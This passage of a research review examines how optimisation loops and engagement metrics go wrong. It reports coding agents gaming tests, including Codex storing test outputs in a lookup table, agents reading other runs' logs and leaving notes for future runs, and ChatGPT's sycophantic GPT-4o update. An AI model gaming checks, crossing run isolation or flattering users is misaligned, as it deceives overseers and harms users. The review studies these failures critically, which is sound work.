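Codex had memorised the most in the first study, but in the second its programs no longer contained memorised verse numbers. Its method also transferred better than Claude Code's. On identifying and splitting verses, its mean held-out error was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code, and the results of its three runs were closer together.

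Codex did worse than Claude Code on the full score, at 0.251 against 0.121, entirely because of one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, so mistaking one of them for recitation added 0.5 to the error. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this a defect of their metric. The defect also undermines a prediction they count as confirmed, that Codex would have a much larger gap between its working and held-out errors than Claude Code. The gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, but without that recording Codex's would have been about 0.064.

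The experiment can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Removing the expected answers took away the material that Codex had copied, and that alone might have been enough. Separating the causes would take a new experiment, as Askarbekuly and colleagues explain, so their data don't support their conclusion, which credits "one paragraph of disclosure" (the notice about the held-out test). They are also right that the difference between Claude Code and Codex may not reflect a lasting trait of either, since each agent had only three runs on one task.

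The team found it had to isolate the runs from one another. In an early attempt at the second study, Codex used a shared version history to read the logs of earlier runs and the unfinished program of a Claude Code run. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The team discarded the contaminated attempts and started again, and used such incidents to draw up five rules for designing evaluators.

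The loop still produced a better system than the one the app's developers had built by hand over several months, and its best program has now replaced that system. The new program had a held-out error of 0.079, against 0.760 for the old system, but this tenfold advantage again depends on a single recording that the old system failed to reject. On verses alone, the old system's error was about 0.26, roughly three times the new program's. The developers also picked this program by its held-out score, so that score probably overstates its accuracy slightly.

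### Tests that check one feature at a time

Software teams often judge an agent's work by whether the code passes a set of tests, particularly when there is too much code for anyone to read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can mislead. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

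In one database task, the visible tests separately checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test might use all three in one query. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests but differed widely on the held-out ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to develop next. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code according to the paper's summary and 27 according to its results section. A typical run may follow a different slope, and program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so nobody could use either figure to predict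 how a particular project will turn out.

In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote code to look up the right entry. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The loop selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

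Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code did not recognise columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, since the visible score overstates how much of the specification the program meets. But a gap between the visible and held-out scores can also mean the agent tried to build the whole system and lacked the skill. Held-out tests that combine features are harder than tests of single features, so a weak but honest programmer would have a gap too. Their finding that less capable models had larger gaps fits this explanation.

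One experiment helps to separate a lack of ability from a lack of incentive. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work, but the original visible tests hadn't required it. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, so better tests helped only where the agent was already capable of passing them.

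The gap persisted as the search went on, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Of the three search methods, the autoresearch rule, which keeps the version with the best visible score, gave Codex its largest gap. Another agent, OpenCode, did better with that rule than with a more elaborate search. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of search method.

### A rare symptom and a misleading accuracy figure

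A held-out test can be misleading if it contains very few of the cases that matter. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) used a loop called Pythia to improve the instructions that a language model follows when it looks for symptoms in doctors' notes. They used 200 notes for development and 200 for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12% and brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, in 3%.

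In two of the seven iterations for brain fog, the model detected none of the cases in the validation notes, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Only about six of the 200 notes (3%) were cases, so a model that missed all six and wrongly flagged four other notes would still classify 190 notes correctly, an accuracy of 95%.

Pythia set targets for sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds, and specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly clears. At each step, it worked on whichever of the two was below target, starting with sensitivity if both were. It did not optimise accuracy, although the group's own web summary, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), calls accuracy "the number most systems optimize for", which could suggest that the loop had chased accuracy and learned to ignore a rare symptom.

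Pythia also used the F1 score to decide when to undo a change:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 is zero if the model finds no cases, no matter how many healthy patients it labels correctly. The accuracy figure could have misled someone reading the results, but the loop was not optimising for it.

A shortage of cases is a more likely cause. If the development notes contained about as many cases of brain fog as the validation notes, missing one more would lower sensitivity by 17 points. Pythia would then rewrite its instructions after a handful of mistakes, overcorrect, and have to reverse course. Cagan and colleagues describe this kind of swing between too strict and too lenient. Their F1 scores only partly support their claim that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. Between the first iteration and the last, F1 fell by 64% for brain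 fog and 17% for chest pain, but by 45% for shortness of breath, the most common of the three.

One attempted remedy was a guiding agent that monitored the loop and instructed it to change direction whenever the results failed to improve. The other was a selector agent that waited for all seven iterations to finish and then picked the one with the best F1 on the development notes.

| Symptom | F1, last iteration | F1, guiding agent | F1, selector |
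|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All the scores in the table are for the validation notes. The guiding agent had reached 0.47 for brain fog on the development notes, so it had fitted those notes closely and learned nothing that carried over to the validation notes.

Choosing a past iteration beat active steering for two symptoms and tied for the third. Cagan and colleagues suggest that steering gives a loop more opportunities to overfit, which is plausible. But the selector chose the first iteration every time, so its advantage came only from ignoring the six later ones. For brain fog, it missed the second iteration, which scored higher at 0.44. The study gives a good reason to keep old versions and to check whether further optimisation is helping, but it tested only one kind of steering,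 and the largest difference is based on about six patients.

### Book groups too small to browse

*AutoResearch at Production Scale*, by Chandran, Kim and colleagues at Amazon (2026), is a longer record of the autoresearch pattern in a commercial setting. It covers more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommendation system.

System A puts books close together in a mathematical space when the same customers buy them. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. Engineers working by hand had reached 3.79% after four weeks. The agent reached 6.90% on its best test date and averaged 6.18% over eleven dates.

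System B sorts books into groups, divides these into smaller groups and divides those again. Its main metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a group are:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × *L*1 + 0.3 × *L*2 + 0.2 × *L*3

*L*1, *L*2 and *L*3 are the average similarities at the first, second and third levels. The agent raised the score from 0.348 to 0.735, but it found a shortcut. Allowing more groups makes each one smaller, and the books in a small group are easier to keep similar. At the deeper levels, the groups shrank until many contained a single book. A group of two nearly identical thrillers is very coherent, but it gives a reader who has finished one only one other book to browse.

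The team responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the groups were usable. They wanted the system to meet criteria for coherence, genre purity (whether the books in a group share a genre) and median group size at the same time. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is structural, so no amount of tuning could have removed it. The record makes that plausible but can't prove it, because the agent could change only the settings and the model's architecture, and a different method might do better. The search was still useful because it led the team to stop tuning and design a separate step that adjusts the groups after the model makes them.

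The researchers tried three partial remedies for what they call metric fixation: they reported several measures to the agent, explained in its instructions why each mattered to customers, and had a person check the results between runs. These steps helped people notice problems, but the agent still never questioned the metric. Written instructions were also a weak safeguard. The agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this had already failed and told it not to try again.

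### Can a single metric hide the fault?

Chandran and colleagues attribute metric fixation to System B alone. They argue that it requires competing criteria, so System A, which had only Recall@6 to optimise, "cannot exhibit it".

Their own definition suggests otherwise. They describe metric fixation as an agent optimising the metric it has without asking whether it is the right one, and an agent with only one metric can do that. In System B, the team discovered the fault by comparing coherence with group size. If they had never measured group size, the groups would have been just as useless, but the record would have shown only a rising score. The absence of this fault from System A's record is therefore weak evidence that System A was free of it.

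The hand-built version of System A could place only books with a record of customers buying them alongside others, which was about 17% of the catalogue, so it could never recommend the other 83%. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, wrote a fallback that placed the missing books using their text.

This is the study's best example of an agent looking beyond its metric. The agent could detect the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. Without them, according to Chandran and colleagues, it would have gone on optimising the 17% indefinitely. They add that coverage and recall trade off against each other, so System A had competing criteria, one of which was missing from its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this kind of omission.

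Recall@6 could also fail in ways that coverage statistics would not reveal. For example, a system could raise it by recommending the next volume of a series to customers who were going to buy it anyway. Chandran and colleagues chose both metrics because they had tracked online results in the past. When they wrote, trials with customers were under way, but they had not yet checked the new systems against what customers did.

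### A loop that stopped trusting its proxy

Another Amazon team reports a loop that did detect when its proxy had failed. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public competition on reasoning puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training methods. Another agent then read a summary of their results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

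The loop had two scores: an internal development score that the agents could compute themselves, and the model's score on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and the development score reached a record while the leaderboard score hardly moved. Giving those puzzles less weight lowered the development score for equations but not the leaderboard score. The planning agent then changed its instructions from raising the development score to trying changes that might lower it but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the puzzle types in the training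 data. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery about what counts as evidence, and contrast it with ordinary optimisation. It is a real achievement, and the agent in Amazon's book study did nothing comparable with its main metric. But people had set rules that the planning agent could not change. These rules already made the leaderboard the authority and required the agent to treat a gap between the two scores as a signal. The agent found for itself where the gap came from and which changes might close it.

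The two Amazon reports are therefore compatible. An agent detected that one measure had failed after people had given it a second measure and told it which to trust. The competition agents never treated the leaderboard as unreliable, and neither report shows an agent working out unaided that the measure it trusts most is wrong.

The leaderboard is also a proxy. The loop checked it after every round, so it was no longer strictly a held-out test, and the agents could have begun to tune their model to it. The gain in the last round was also only one point, and by round 2 chance differences between runs had already made small gains in the development score unreliable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

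## Engagement as a target in social media feeds and ChatGPT

Companies with millions of users optimise their feeds and chatbots through A/B testing. Engineers give a changed version to a small random group of users and compare their behaviour with that of other users. The version that scores better on the company's chosen metrics usually goes to everyone. Blog posts, leaked documents and employees' accounts show how YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI chose those metrics and why they kept changing them.

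### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2011 the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations, and his team used machine learning to maximise clicks. Business Insider reports that views rose sharply, but that users often switched between videos instead of finishing long ones. On YouTube's blog in 2021, Goodrow gave the example of a viewer who wants footage of a Wimbledon match and keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it. Each click counted as a view even though the viewer had not found the footage.

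YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared recommending videos by views to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to it. YouTube began basing recommendations mainly on how long people watched that March, and did the same for search in October. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, so a team that still judged itself by views would have reversed the change.

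YouTube said at the time that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and also brought in more revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that both explanations may be true, but they point to different answers about whose interests the new metric mainly served. They say it is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people find absorbing but don't value afterwards.

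Creators soon adapted to the new metric. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made theirs longer to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube replied that neither change would necessarily work, because the system rewarded videos that lengthened the whole viewing session.

Watch time was also flawed, because it included time that was not well spent. Goodrow gave the example of nights when he had stayed up watching random videos instead of learning something. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2021 the company was measuring "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. Few viewers fill in the surveys, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings,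 and YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data. This check cannot show whether a rating reflects what the viewer gained.

Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, as Goodrow points out, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators therefore assess the accuracy of news and information videos, and their judgements can overrule the other signals, including viewer ratings. In a decade, YouTube went from counting clicks to counting hours watched, then to counting only hours that viewers rated highly, with exceptions for content it considered harmful.

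### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and the company responded with a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. Staff also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

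Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights that Facebook chose for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply, so the company may have used more than one set of point values.

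Staff had little more than a month to set these weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that who the other person was mattered more than the kind of interaction. They also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they valued. For example, many people in the surveys placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with no added text still counted five times as much as a like.

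The formula also didn't distinguish kind comments from cruel ones. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, so a short insult could score as high as a message of condolence. Even a stranger's significant comment was worth 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, but many users surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz say time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note saying that time spent looking at News Feeds rose during 2018. The two reports may describe different measures or periods.

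Publishers and politicians complained too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook, and nobody could observe the same elections under the old formula. But an internal study in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments, which supports part of the complaint.

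### Revising the formula

Some of Facebook's revisions concerned usage rather than anger. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer worked for increasing the number of sessions. The team was judging a measure of meaningful contact by whether it increased use, which suggests that use was the more important goal.

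Facebook applied the same test to a proposal from its integrity team, which worked on harmful content. The formula boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Removing the boost for civic and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The team then asked to extend it. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for users' well-being, but a large enough drop in it could now block a change meant to protect them.

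The "angry" emoji was originally worth 5 points, like every other reaction. Facebook cut it to 1.5 and, around October 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Metz found a note from July 2020 showing that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active on Facebook.

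Reason objects that critics made too much of the angry emoji, because "love" carried the same extra weight and users clicked it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million). The formula didn't single out anger, but the totals don't show which posts benefited from each emoji. Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, so those reactions could have done a large share of the harm despite being a small share of the clicks.

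Nieman Lab also describes a failed safeguard. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged bad, which pushed most such posts well down the feed. But a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. This is a practical example of the heavy tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied, in which rare, extreme scores determine what an optimiser selects.

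### A model of impulsive and considered choice

Facebook and YouTube inferred what people wanted from their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a bowl of crisps at a party to explain the problem. A guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps may want more or may hope the host will take the bowl away, but a kind host who looks only at how much has been eaten will refill it.

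Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Each item in a feed has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse to see another. They call this "moreishness". If the impulse doesn't come, the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. While it is, an item is worth *v* on average, and doing something else instead would be worth *W*. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

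items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the considered self enjoys the feed. The second covers the items the user then views on impulse, each of which subtracts *W* for lost time. With invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
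|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

A company that sees sessions lengthen from five items to eight can't tell whether it has raised the user's net benefit from 5 to 8 or cut it to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always gives the user a net benefit of zero. As the feed becomes more moreish, engagement climbs steadily to 10, then drops to zero because the considered self stops visiting. The company could mistake longer sessions for greater benefit even if it cared only about its users and earned nothing from advertising.

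Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. If more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge, much as the proxy and the goal did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender. How long they rise together depends on the content available.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives another reason why behavioural data favour the impulsive self. Quick reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them more easily. Users can try to correct the system by ignoring what tempts them, but this means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) proves in a related model that this is worthwhile only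 for users who look far enough ahead. A button that takes a little effort to press, and so shows real disapproval, makes correcting the system much easier. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots, using the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the user and so delays progress.

The model assumes that a person's considered self is always right about how to spend an evening, which someone might reasonably deny. It also assumes that users can judge what a visit will be worth to them and that past use doesn't change their tastes, so it leaves out part of what makes a habit hard to break.

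### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement matches preference by asking 806 American Twitter users to rate tweets in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

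The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied among the chronological tweets.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
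| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better than chronological order at showing people what they said they wanted, but readers preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a team that looked only at time spent would have missed the failure on political tweets.

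Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for may therefore surround them with their own opinions. The researchers could largely avoid this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which meant adding a goal of their own to the users' preferences.

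The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the changes in readers' feelings lasted. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to rate tweets that they might have scrolled past. Ranking may have influenced the chronological feed too, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

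A more recent field experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers surveyed participants weekly for two months, so their evidence on enjoyment goes beyond first impressions.

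### The case for counting return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the considered self decides whether to visit at all, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. This partly supports defenders of engagement metrics, who can argue that people don't keep coming back to a product that gives them nothing. However, in the table above, users still return to the most engaging feed when the net benefit has fallen to zero.

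The argument is strongest for a service that people pay for, such as Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the viewing records of two million US Netflix users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They then estimated how much less people would watch with other recommendation methods.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement |
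|---|---|
| An older personalised method, which Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The study also found that recommendations worked mainly by matching titles to people. People who got a recommendation for a title were more likely to watch it than an average user who didn't. About 51% of this difference came from their existing tastes, 42% from the recommendation having more effect on them than on other people, and only 7% from the effect it would have had on anyone. This is some evidence that Netflix viewers don't simply watch whatever the company recommends.

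However, the study measures only viewing. A title counted if someone watched it for a set number of minutes on a given day, whether or not they were glad they had. Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier research linking engagement and variety to satisfaction and retention, and say higher retention should also mean customers are better off, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They estimated the losses from their model rather than by switching anyone to the older systems, though the model's predictions matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

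Products that gave up a source of clicks provide better evidence that quality and engagement can go together. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding posts for angry emoji reactions. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that some harmful optimisation brings no commercial benefit.

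Returning to a free app every day is weaker evidence of its value than paying for it every month, because returning takes less thought and no money. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in 2024 and recruited another 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used ChatGPT more. Either way, their frequent use wasn't proof that ChatGPT was serving them well.

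### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a chatbot tuned to its users' approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller history.

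OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

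An example with invented scores shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although the individual scores are the same.

The new version generally did well in the offline tests that OpenAI runs before users see a model, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and patterns of use. Part of it therefore measured the same approval that the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things.

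Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against good metrics and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI now calls wrong.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

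### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the team responsible for the product.

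Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. According to four employees, the one known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH "off". Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

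The employees remember a more specific warning than the one OpenAI described. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both sides agree that people raised doubts before the launch and that managers gave more weight to the numbers.

The accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may each have contributed. Records like these show that the failure happened and how people made the decision, but not how much each signal contributed. That would require training the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward and comparing the results. Williams and colleagues' laboratory experiments isolate the effect of user feedback in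 that way, but on a much smaller model with simulated users.

The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the public complaints. Those complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and most of the others may have liked HH. But what the average user preferred could still have been a bad guide to what OpenAI should release.

### ChatGPT after the rollback

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

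Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. It isn't possible to tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway. Averages are a poor way to look for this kind of harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but even if all of them gave the product the lowest rating, the average would barely move.

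GPT-5 validated users less and dealt better with delusional thinking. Some users found it cold, and within days of the launch their protests persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers. Four employees said that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, which included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal targeted the same measure that had favoured HH, though it doesn't show that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery.

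OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it daily, and that some of them were trying to recreate it on their own computers. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. A retention figure would not distinguish the people it helped from those who had become dependent on it.

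In its newer models, OpenAI lets users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. This allows for differences in taste, but it doesn't settle whether choosing a more flattering assistant is good for the user. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the New York Times that it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Netflix makes essentially the same argument about retention. Anthropic, a rival, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process.

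### Engagement design in court

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over people who had used ChatGPT. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide that April. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The conversations in which the safeguards are weakest are therefore also the ones that score highest on engagement.

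Cases against social media companies have gone further. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million in damages. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that the verdict came a day after another in New Mexico. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies were found liable for designing their services to be addictive.

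The judge upheld the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too. Another trial of Meta began in August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

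The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person's injury and the products as a whole. A jury can find that a company designed a service to be addictive without working out how much of the harm came from its ranking formula and how much from features such as autoplay. Engineers would still need an experiment to find out which metric to change.

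## How to define and test a measure of success before automating

James Phoenix, who writes guides to building software with AI agents, argues in *Autonomous Loops Need a Scoring Function* (2026) that engineers should put a task in an optimisation loop only if they can write its score as a function of its output. He adds that, to work well, a loop needs a clear metric, an evaluation that uses few enough resources to repeat many times, and a small space of settings to search.

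One of Phoenix's own examples shows the limit of the rule. He calls optimising online posts for engagement "almost perfectly suited" to loops. A program can easily count clicks and replies, and a post has only a few settings, such as its opening line and its length. Facebook's points for comments were also clear and easy to count, but they rewarded insults as well as kind remarks. Phoenix warns that a loop without all three conditions becomes an expensive random walk. A loop that meets all three but has the wrong metric may do worse, because it moves steadily in the wrong direction. He leaves people to check whether the metric is still right but doesn't say how.

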